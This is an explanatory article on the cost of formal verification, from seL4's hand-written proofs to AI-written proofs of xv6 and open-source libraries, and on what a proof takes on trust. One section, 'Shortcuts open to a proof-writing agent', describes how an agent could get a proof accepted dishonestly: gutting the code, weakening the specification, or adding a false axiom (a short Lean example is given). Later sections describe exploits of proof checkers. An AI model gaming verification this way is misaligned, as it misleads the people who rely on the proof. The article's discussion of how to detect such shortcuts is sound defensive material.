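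The nine person-years spent on tools and libraries produced things that any proof about C code would need, including a precise model of memory, a translator from C into Isabelle, and basic facts about the fixed-size numbers that processors use. The team estimated that with these in place it could verify a similar new kernel in six person-years instead of 20.

The proof also changed the kernel. The first refinement led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these fixed bugs, and the others made the proof easier. In the C code, the team fixed the bugs found during the proof and made another 54 changes purely to help the proof. The people writing the proof could ask the kernel's designers to rearrange code, and the designers could predict the effect on speed. The team considered this cooperation essential to finishing on time.

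### Repairing a proof after a change

A change to verified code can invalidate parts of the proof. The seL4 team reruns all its proofs automatically after each change to find the parts that no longer work, and people then have to repair them. In *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification* (2021), the seL4 developers Klein and Kolanski describe change as inevitable and proof repair as extra work.

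The effort needed to verify a change depends mainly on how many invariants it affects. A small optimisation that took a day to write typically took one person two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and write, and adjusting the proof took less than one person-week.

Changes that affect the whole kernel take far more work. When the team added interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces to its first version, repairing and extending the proof took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time the team had already spent on verification. The existing invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the additions brought many new ones, and the team had to show that every system call preserved them.

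Another change added reply capabilities, single-use tokens that let a program answer a message. It affected less than 5 per cent of the code but took about one person-year to verify. The kernel had previously created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, but now it had to do so whenever a message arrived. Some of the conditions for doing this safely turned out to be false at those points, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and re-prove them for the whole kernel.

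Adding a new theorem can also mean repairing old proofs. Proving confidentiality took 40.7 person-months. The team spent 20.4 of them on the proof itself, 18.5 on removing choices from the abstract specification and repairing the functional correctness proof to match, and the rest on changing the scheduler.

Klein and colleagues point out that verified code needs no later fixes for implementation bugs, a common kind of maintenance, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

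### How effort grows with size

In three studies of finished proofs, the seL4 group looked for ways to predict how long a new proof would take. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* summarises these studies.

For each system call, Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) compared the length of the specification with the length of the C code, counting only the parts that the call uses. The two lengths rose together in roughly a straight line, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. A standard industry method for estimating software size from requirements predicted the length of the code poorly.

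*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared the length of proofs with the effort of writing them in nine projects connected with seL4. The relation was again close to a straight line, which accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation between projects (R² = 0.914). A similar comparison of 24 individual contributions gave an R² of 0.93, although the number of lines per week was noticeably different.

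In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its statement, so a statement twice as large needed a proof about four times as long. They measured a statement's size by counting the different definitions it involved. The study covered 15,018 lemmas, the smaller theorems that make up a large proof, with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other large Isabelle projects. The relation held in all six projects, and for the invariants of seL4's abstract specification it had an R² of 0.937.

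In most of the projects, the fit was much weaker until the researchers left out definitions that a statement mentioned but its proof never used. Before the proof exists, an engineer can only guess which definitions those will be. The number of lines of proof for a statement of a given size also varied widely between projects. A later study of Isabelle's public archive found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 collections of proofs, though those that fitted best were mostly about software.

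Together, the three studies suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and therefore roughly with the square of the code's size. No one has tested this directly, and a lemma's statement is different from the specification of a whole system. Heiser still finds it plausible, because the work of proving an invariant depends on both how much data it concerns and how much code can change that data. A kernel with twice as many invariants and twice as many operations has four times as many pairs of invariant and operation to check.

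*Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) proposes a way to estimate effort without data from similar projects, but evaluates it on only one kernel.

### What a million lines might take

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about 2.3 person-years per thousand lines. At the same rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Leaving out the work on tools and libraries, which a later project could reuse, lowers the estimate to about 1,260.

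These estimates assume that effort grows in proportion to size. A million lines is about 115 times the size of seL4. If effort grew with the square of size, the proof would take about 13,200 times as much effort as seL4's, or roughly 264,000 person-years. The studies do not justify extending the relation so far beyond the systems they measured, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much the total depends on how effort grows with size.

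Dividing the system into modules could bring the figure back down. If verifying a system of size S takes effort proportional to S², verifying k independent modules of size S/k takes effort proportional to k × (S/k)², or S²/k. With 115 modules the size of seL4, the total returns to 2,300 person-years. With 1,000 modules of 1,000 lines each, it falls to about 264. As Heiser says, this arithmetic underestimates the effort. Separate modules need more specification in total than a single system does, and somebody must also prove that the modules together do what the whole system should.

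He doubts the method would have helped with seL4, where almost everything is connected to everything else. Klein expected ordinary applications to be easier to divide, but in 2010 he still considered it infeasible to prove the functional correctness of systems with millions of lines of code.

Reusing earlier proofs saves effort too. The integrity proof built on the finished proof of functional correctness and took 7.4 person-months. The team estimated that proving integrity directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as much effort. It estimated that a direct proof of confidentiality would have taken at least 20 person-years, compared with the 3.4 it spent.

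Another way to save effort is to generate part of the proof automatically. The seL4 group's language Cogent has a compiler that produces C code together with a proof that the C matches the Cogent program, so people need only verify the Cogent program against its specification. Heiser's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) reports that two operations of a file system written in Cogent took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines to verify, compared with 1.4 for seL4. However, the two operations totalled only 500 lines, and file systems written in Cogent used about twice as much processor time as handwritten ones.

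Some larger systems have needed less effort per line than seL4. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, has 250,000 lines and took more than 50 person-years, possibly as little as 0.2 per thousand lines. Software for the Sizewell B nuclear power station has 150,000 lines and took 250 person-years, or 1.7 per thousand. These projects used different tools and proved different properties, so they do not establish how the effort of a proof like seL4's would grow with the size of the system. For example, the properties proved for iFACTS included the absence of run-time errors, and its specification was only about a third as long as the code.

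### Cost per line

Supporters of verification argue that these proofs take a reasonable amount of effort compared with other ways of making software highly reliable. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, evaluators grade products from EAL1 (lowest) to EAL7 (highest). An industry rule of thumb is that EAL6 software costs about $1,000 per line. Klein and colleagues calculated that seL4 cost $362 per line to write and prove functionally correct, and that the security proofs added $78 per line. They estimated that a similar new kernel would cost $127 per line.

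The range of $200 to $400 per line comes from Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*. The lower figure is the estimated cost of doing similar work again. The paper came from the defence company General Dynamics, which planned to use seL4 in its products, and NICTA, the research organisation where the seL4 team worked, so both had an interest in showing that verification was affordable.

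Cost per line also depends on the price of a person-year. Klein had earlier given $700 per line for the project's full 25 person-years. For 8,700 lines of code, that is about $244,000 per person-year, while the later figure of $362 per line implies about $139,000. This difference explains most of the gap between the two per-line figures. The 2009 paper on the proof gave the cost of EAL6 as $10,000 per line, a typing error that its authors later corrected.

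The comparison with EAL6 is imperfect. The EAL6 figure of $1,000 per line matches an estimate by Green Hills, which makes a competing kernel, and includes evaluation and certification, which the seL4 figures leave out. But EAL6 requires only a partly formal description of the design and no proof about the code. If the cost per line stayed the same as the system grew, a million lines would cost $362 million at $362 per line and $1 billion at the EAL6 rate.

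A standard program for estimating development effort suggests that a conventional kernel the size of seL4 would take four person-years. The team spent 22.7 person-years on seL4, between five and six times as much, and predicted that writing and verifying a similar kernel would take eight, twice as much. Heiser argues that such comparisons understate the effort unverified software takes because they ignore the later work of finding and fixing its bugs. They also leave out the work of repairing seL4's proofs each time somebody adds a feature.

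## What does verification cost now that AI writes the proofs?

For most software, living with bugs has been cheaper than proving their absence. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI was about to change this and bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He gave the example of seL4, whose proof took about half a person-day per line of C, and guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. He added that users bear much of the cost of bugs, so developers have even less reason to pay for proofs.

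Proof-writing suits AI because a proof assistant catches the mistakes. If a language model produces a plausible but wrong step, the proof assistant rejects it with an error message. An AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out a long task by running tools and reacting to the results) can then try something else. Kleppmann expected this process to become fully automatic within a few years. He also expected demand for verification to grow, because people could ask for a proof that AI-written code is correct instead of reviewing the code themselves.

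Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps independently when it was new, but still needed a human "project manager". Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a more automatic project, in which AI produced 1,276 translations from Rocq into Lean. A tool generated the specification of a correct translation in each case, so nobody had to define it by hand. Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed three person-months to write the translations and 2.5 person-years to verify them. Translation is a favourable case, because the original text already determines the right answer. Proofs about working software that was written without verification in mind are a harder test of Kleppmann's prediction, and researchers published several in the autumn of 2026.

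### The xv6 kernel in 102 days

xv6 is a small Unix-like kernel from MIT that students learn from and extend. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, fewer than seL4, but it includes a file system and device drivers, which seL4 leaves to ordinary programs. It also runs on several cores at once and allows interrupts during system calls, two complications that the seL4 proofs largely avoid.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6 with the help of Claude Code (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The proof is about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. It took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem, including the time to build MachCSL, the framework in which the agents wrote the proofs.

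The seL4 and CompCert teams wrote new programs and shaped them to suit the proof, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified an existing kernel, xv6. Apart from fixing bugs, they made only a few minor changes, such as disabling unsafe code that helps students with debugging. As a teaching kernel, xv6 is probably still easier to verify than most existing software of its size, since its developers had every reason to keep it simple.

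The proof is about machine code. Building xv6 produces a kernel file of 8,725 instructions and a disk image containing the first user programs. The theorem assumes that the machine starts with exactly those bytes in its memory and on its disk, so nobody has to trust the compiler, assembler or linker.

For the processor, the authors used the formal description of RISC-V adopted by the organisation behind the standard and written in a language called Sail. They added their own models of shared memory, devices and power failures. In the combined model, eight cores run at once, and one core can take a step while another is partway through an instruction. For example, one core may change a page table, the structure that maps a program's addresses to physical memory, while another is looking up an address in it. Power can fail between any two steps.

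### The theorem about the console

The main theorem concerns only what someone outside the machine can observe, which is the power going on and off and the characters sent and received over the serial console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system must print only "hello world" or one of a fixed set of errors, such as failing to start the program because memory has run out. The theorem also covers the start-up message, the shell's prompt, and a handful of other commands that the user can combine. Files must survive a loss of power, so after `echo again > f` and a restart, `cat f | grep a` must print "again".

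This short statement depends on nearly the whole kernel. To print the right words, xv6 has to find the `echo` program on the disk, load it into memory, set up its page tables, share the cores between processes and pass the output to the console driver. The theorem would be false if a bug in any of these steps could change the output, on any core and under any timing of interrupts. The proof covers the machine code of the kernel, the shell and the other commands.

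The console theorem rests on a more general theorem about the kernel's invariants, which matters when the user does something the console theorem doesn't cover. For example, the command `echo xx > /sh` overwrites the shell, and the console theorem then no longer restricts what appears on the screen. The kernel's invariants still hold, so the user cannot corrupt the kernel this way. They also hold when the user runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox.

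The console theorem is a safety property, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator and watch it print. That shows that the kernel does something useful, but it can't show that every command eventually finishes, and they have proved no liveness property. They also haven't proved noninterference, so one process might still learn another's data. By contrast, seL4 has a proof that every system call finishes and, in some configurations, a proof of confidentiality.

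The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would crash the kernel. It also exposed one bug in the Sail description of RISC-V and one in the tool that translates Sail into Lean. The error in the RISC-V description is more worrying because that description is part of the trusted base. Attempting a proof can reveal such an error if the error makes a true fact about the machine impossible to prove, but an error that makes the proof easier may go unnoticed.

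### How the proof copes with eight cores

Two cores that each execute ten instructions can interleave them in 184,756 ways. A kernel has far too many possible orderings to handle each one separately in a proof, so MachCSL uses concurrent separation logic, a method for reasoning about one core at a time.

When several cores increment a shared counter, each increment takes three instructions: load the value, add one, and store the result. If two cores both load 5 before either stores, both store 6 and one increment is lost. Kernels prevent this with a lock, a memory cell that contains 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it.

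The proof keeps a record of ownership for memory. Owning the counter means knowing its value and knowing that no other core can read or write it. An invariant ties the lock to the counter:

The lock cell contains 0 when the lock owns the counter and 1 when it does not.

The proof of an increment then goes as follows.

- The core takes the lock with an instruction that writes 1 to the cell and returns the old value in a single indivisible step. If the old value was 1, another core holds the lock, so this core gains nothing and tries again. If it was 0, the lock owned the counter until that moment, and ownership passes to this core.
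- The core loads, adds and stores. As the owner, it can rely on the counter staying the same between the load and the store, so the proof can treat the three instructions as an ordinary sequential program.
- The core writes 0 to the cell and gives ownership back to the lock, which makes the first half of the invariant true again.

A general theorem shows that if the proof for every core follows these rules, the result holds for every interleaving. Devices follow the same rules. When the kernel instructs the disk controller to fill a region of memory, ownership of that region passes to the controller and returns to the kernel when the transfer is complete.

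A Hoare triple describes the state after a program finishes, but a kernel is not supposed to finish. MachCSL therefore treats the whole system as one endless loop. The proof of each function shows that the processor can keep running safely forever if the caller's proof shows the same for the code that runs after the function returns.

### What the two authors did themselves

Kaashoek and Zeldovich set out the overall plan in detail and were heavily involved in designing the layers of the proof, the abstractions and the intermediate specifications. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They did not need to read the 1.6 million lines, because Rocq checks that the proof establishes the final theorem.

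The 102 days are calendar time. Even if both authors had worked every day, the total would be 204 person-days, less than one person-year at 220 working days a year. Both had years of experience with kernels and verification, and a team without that experience would probably need longer.

The agents also repair the proof. It refers to exact machine code, so a small change to the C source can shift addresses throughout the kernel and break many proofs at once. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that repairing the proofs by hand after every recompilation is impractical, and report that agents do it without much help. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved the entire xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean.

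### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

Most open-source libraries have no formal specification, and writing one for each would take people a long time. Many do have fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass a string of bytes to the library. A tool called a fuzzer runs each test repeatedly on varied inputs to look for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for widely used open-source software.

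Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents a collaboration with Theorem in which Claude turned such tests into proofs for 123 libraries. In simplified form, a test for a library that reads documents might look like this:

```
test(data):
    document := parse(data)
    release(document)
```

A fuzzer chooses one value of `data` after another. The theorem covers all of them:

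For every byte string `data` shorter than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

The number of such strings has more than 150 million digits. The test's author has already chosen which functions to call and what counts as a failure, so the only new part is "for every".

The theorem's value depends on the test. The test above would accept a parser that ignored its input and always returned an empty document. A more demanding test might compress the data, decompress it, and assert that the result equals the original. The matching theorem would establish that the library loses no data on any input below the limit.

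The project covered 239 test entry points and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, some 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology news site OpenNET. The same article reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions.

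OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs in these libraries that earlier fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. These fixes may be the project's most useful result, because they help everyone who runs the libraries, whereas a theorem applies only under its assumptions. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

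The proofs rest on restrictive assumptions. They cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V processors, and they assume a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. Each program is statically linked, so its file includes all the library code it uses. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking and abnormal hardware behaviour among the remaining risks. A theorem about one entry point also does not cover any part of the library that the test never calls.

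The 239 entry points also do not cover everything Claude attempted, since Anthropic is releasing specifications for tests that it could not prove, as EconoTimes notes. In some cases Claude had to repair the code first, so the theorem is about the repaired version. Zeldovich contributed to this project and is also an author of the xv6 proof, so the two results are not entirely independent evidence of what other teams could achieve.

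### Proofs for the processors people use

Few people run these libraries on RISC-V. Desktop computers and servers mostly use x86 processors, and their Linux programs usually rely on glibc, a much more complicated C library than the one in Anthropic's proofs, musl. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards covering these systems. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and on 30 October published a Lean model and their first proofs.

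Leip illustrates the extra difficulty with `strcmp`, a function that compares text. The musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions, four of them jumps. On the processor Zellic chose, glibc uses a hand-optimised version with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The proof has to cover this version even if the program never compares text, because glibc calls `strcmp` during startup. For simple C programs, glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V before it reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins.

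Zellic's main theorem covers one complete program from launch to exit, including its memory use, input and output. Every run that reaches `main` must end in a specified way. The theorem allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, but limits what it can print before then. It assumes one model of processor, that every request to the operating system for memory succeeds, and that nothing outside the process interferes. Zellic has shown that such proofs are possible on x86, but has not yet shown what it would cost to repeat them for larger programs.

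Easier proofs can also change which programs are worth writing. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, with a separate version of each algorithm for six types of processor. Hand-tuned assembly is fast, but reviewers find it hard to check, so the developers rely on proofs. Lean specifications describe each algorithm and each processor, and the proofs show that the code computes the right result and takes the same time whatever the secret data is. The developers can therefore optimise as aggressively as they like, whereas CompCert's designers accepted somewhat slower code to keep their proofs simpler.

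### The new figures beside seL4

The table compares the two largest Rocq projects with the original seL4 proof. The figures for xv6 come from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, and those for the libraries from EconoTimes and OpenNET.

| Project | Code | Proof (lines) | Ratio of proof to code | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 per line | 20 person-years |
| xv6, with AI | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, or 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 240 per line, or 183 per instruction | 102 days, two authors |
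| 123 libraries, with AI | 239 test entry points, with one program at about 18,000 instructions | 180 million, with about 600,000 for that program | 33 per instruction for that program | a few weeks, 15 named contributors |

The table's rows measure different things. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's C code does everything in its specification when running on one core. The xv6 theorem covers machine code on eight cores but specifies only certain console behaviour and the kernel's invariants. Most of the library theorems exclude only crashes and similar failures. This narrower goal may explain why the library proofs needed far fewer lines per instruction than the xv6 proof. The seL4 figure measures work, while the others measure calendar time. It also includes building tools and libraries, whereas the later projects could start from Rocq and other mature tools. The table leaves out the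 cost of running the AI models.

Even so, these mismatches can't explain such a large difference in human effort. The xv6 proof is eight times as long as seL4's and took at most about a twentieth of the human time. Proof length was a good guide to human effort in the seL4 projects, but it no longer is, because nobody has to write or read most of the lines.

If effort grew in proportion to code size, verifying a million lines would take at most about 140 person-years at the xv6 rate, compared with 2,300 at the seL4 rate. If effort grew with the square of size, the xv6 figure would rise to about 21,000 person-years. Neither AI project shows which estimate is closer, because xv6 is smaller than seL4 and the library project verified many separate programs rather than one large one.

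### Shortcuts open to a proof-writing agent

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a given statement about a given program. It cannot check whether the statement is the one somebody wanted proved, or whether the program is the one people will run. An AI agent told to get a proof accepted may therefore succeed without doing the intended work.

The sum in the faulty binary search can overflow, so an agent cannot prove that it never does. The agent might edit the code instead. Rewriting the sum so that it stays in range is a proper repair. Replacing the whole search with a function that always returns "not found" would also remove the overflow, and would make it easy to prove that the function never crashes. Or the agent could leave the code alone and weaken the specification until the proof is vacuous.

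Another route is to add an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Some axioms are a normal part of mathematics, but a false one makes everything provable, as these two lines of Lean show:

```
axiom shortcut : 1 = 2
theorem anything (P : Prop) : P := absurd shortcut (by decide)
```

The first line assumes that 1 equals 2. The second uses this contradiction to prove an arbitrary statement P, and Lean accepts the proof. The command `#print axioms anything` lists `shortcut` among the theorem's assumptions. Rocq has a similar command.

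People can catch edits to the program by setting the code and the theorem in advance and comparing them with what the agent returns. The xv6 theorem refers to the exact bytes of the kernel, and the matching source code is public, so other people can check which program the proof is about. The library project needed more care because Claude's job included repairing bugs. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for tests that needed no changes to the code. Where Claude did change the code, someone has to judge whether each change fixes a bug or just avoids a difficult proof.

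Kleppmann thought it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker", but a flaw in Lean has since shown that this depends on which features a proof uses. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case in which Lean's two ways of evaluating a program gave different results. The ordinary evaluator computed that a certain piece of text was empty, while native evaluation, which runs compiled code, computed that it contained words. Together, the two results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Trail of Bits used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem.

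Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error behind the flaw about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Trail of Bits advises anyone who receives a proof from outside to follow Lean's guidance on validating it. The advice matters more when agents write the proofs, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts might come across such a flaw without looking for it.

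### Where the human work goes

Writing the formal specifications took only 0.5 of the 20.5 person-years that the seL4 team spent on its proof and tools. If AI could do all the rest, nearly all the human work would disappear. The xv6 project suggests that AI can't yet do all the rest, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich also had to work out how to divide the proof into manageable parts.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but they have a good example. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to formally describe one of Anthropic's software kits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. They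 object only to treating such a run as evidence that the rest of the code is correct. A proof shows only that a model meets its specification, and in a fully automatic run it is possible that nobody has checked either.

Checking the specifications and models that a proof relies on can take a lot of work. The proof about the messaging protocol Signal in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) requires readers to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, three times the length of seL4's C code. Leip expects the work per program to fall over time because many proofs can share the same processor model and proof checker, so readers would only have to examine the statement about each new program.

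Kleppmann was right that AI would make verification cheaper, and for some kinds of software it happened sooner than he expected. There is less evidence that verification has become mainstream. Most of these projects come from AI companies, verification specialists and university researchers, and the people who guided them had skills that most programmers lack. Kleppmann also foresaw that the hard part would become knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about, and suggested that AI might help with that too.

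In one part of Anthropic's project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python programming language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. Such a proof is of little use if the description is wrong, so the project also tested the interpreter against the standard version of Python. According to OpenNET, both ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and their results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases. The roughly 850 programs on which they differed were all known edge cases.

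## What does a proof take on trust?

lean-zip is a file compression program that ten AI agents wrote in Lean. They proved that, for any data shorter than a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed version returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the attacker would not know the code was verified, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. After nearly 106 million runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code, but a ZIP file of only 156 bytes could make the program write past the end of a buffer.

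A ZIP file records the size of the data it contains, and in this one the recorded size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Nobody had verified the part of lean-zip that reads this number, and it requested a buffer of that size. Lean's runtime, the support code in every compiled Lean program, then added 24 bytes for its own records. The sum wrapped round to 23, just as the one in the faulty binary search wrapped round to a negative number. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and read the file into them.

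The trusted base of lean-zip includes the runtime, the file-reading code, Lean's proof checker, the compilers and the processor. Each of these layers has failed in at least one verified system.

### The proof checker

Suppose a theorem states that a program P never does anything forbidden, on any input x, at any step s. Anyone can check a single case by running P on x for s steps. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* uses this fact to work out what a proof of such a theorem relies on.

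If the logic proves a safety theorem that is false, then P does something forbidden on some input x₀ at some step s₀. That run is a finite calculation, so the logic can also prove that it happens. The logic then proves both that P misbehaves and that it never does, which makes it inconsistent. A safety theorem proved in a consistent logic is therefore true of the model. But Gödel showed that no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency, so *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) concludes that the proof still depends on an unproved statement, namely that the logic is consistent.

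Bugs in the programs that check proofs are a more practical worry. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar's Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture appeared online. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the proof, and so did Nanoda, a separately written checker. Openwall (2026) reports that it took until 28 July to trace the result to a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs. The kernel did not fully check certain data types with an unused parameter, so a malicious program could prove any statement, even a false one.

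Nanoda did not have that bug, but Kumar had exploited an unrelated one in Nanoda at the same time, according to the notes for version 4.32.2, which fixed the Lean bug (Lean, 2026). Using two checkers protects well against honest mistakes, because a mistaken proof is unlikely to trigger different bugs in both. It protects less well against somebody who is looking for bugs, which now takes little effort with AI.

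In September the notes for version 4.34.0, also from Lean (2026), listed three more ways to prove a false statement, all found with OpenAI's internal models. One used another overflow. Lean counts the references to each object in 32 bits, and a proof could create so many that the count wrapped round. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, Lean could then free an object still in use, and an attacker could exploit this to prove a false statement.

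All three exploits need a specially constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. Isabelle, another proof assistant and the one the seL4 team used, has had such bugs too, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz episode.

Some Lean proofs also depend on far more than the kernel because they use native evaluation, the feature behind Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this feature extends the trusted base to Lean's entire compiler.

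### The compiler

On one version of Ubuntu Linux, the compiler GCC translated a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe this error and a three-year search for others in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, its main open-source rival.

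Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran each version and compared the checksums. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the majority, they took that compiler to be wrong.

Comparing compilers by majority vote works only if every test program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation with no defined meaning and 52 cases in which the compiler may choose between several meanings. Csmith analyses each program while generating it, and adds checks where necessary, so that neither can affect the checksum. The majority could still be wrong if several compilers shared a mistake, but the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

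Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off.

Six of CompCert's errors were in the front end, which had no proof at the time. One affected the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the code CompCert generated gave false because it did not treat the comparison as signed. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

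The researchers found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified middle part, which optimises the program, but they found such errors in the same part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they had not been able to make the version of CompCert then under development produce wrong code.

This is strong evidence because the researchers had tuned Csmith to find errors in that part of a compiler. It is not conclusive, since Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation. Wrong code was also rare in the better conventional compilers. In a separate comparison using a million programs, the newest GCC release produced wrong code in about 0.005 per cent of tests.

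Proofs about machine code, like the one for xv6, avoid this problem. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that researchers need a model of the processor for such proofs, but not of every programming language. He still considers the trusted base huge, because it includes the processor model and, for ordinary programs, a model of Linux.

### The model of the machine

Two of the errors that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert came from its model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves memory for a function's variables holds the amount in a 16-bit field, which can store numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432 in that field. Its model set no limit on the number, so the proof was valid for the model but not for a real PowerPC. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler, the next tool in the sequence, to catch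 such values, and it did.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a subtler error in the official RISC-V model while verifying xv6. Each entry in a page table records where a page of memory is, whether the entry is valid, and whether a program has used the page. The model allowed this sequence:

- Core 1 reads a valid entry.
- Core 2 clears the entry so that the kernel can reuse the page.
- Core 1 writes its old copy back, now marked as used, and the entry becomes valid again.

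A program could then reach memory that the kernel had already given to another program. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the problem because they couldn't prove their invariant about page tables. The model's developers agreed it was an error. The fix makes the processor check and update the entry in one indivisible step.

Moving the proof from Rocq to Lean exposed an error in the Lean translation of the model. In the original, "A and B" skips B if A is false, but the Lean version always ran both, so any changes B made to the processor's state took effect even when A was false.

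A more detailed model can also expose errors in the software. RISC-V processors may keep recently used instructions in a cache that is not automatically updated when memory changes. xv6 did not clear this cache after loading a new program, so a core could run instructions from an old one. Verification using a model without an instruction cache would not have revealed this error.

Even this model assumes that each core's writes reach the other cores in order. The RISC-V standard allows processors to reorder them, and the theorem does not cover xv6 on processors that do.

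### Unverified glue code

Verified code usually needs some unverified code to connect it to the network, the disk and the operating system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by testing the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets and made disk operations fail.

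| Layer | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Glue code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Most of the glue-code bugs came from wrong assumptions about the environment the code ran in. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its glue code sent updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the 11 bugs could make servers crash or hang. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems and no bugs in its glue code.

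The researchers counted one crash under glue code, although it happened inside code generated from a verified function. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, another server built a list of them with a function that called itself once per entry. That server ran out of stack memory, which the proof had treated as unlimited.

IronFleet's tools could report success without checking anything. The download combined a 64-bit copy of the solver Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 crashed. The build tool read the error count but not the crash message that followed it, so it reported any program as verified, even one containing a false assertion.

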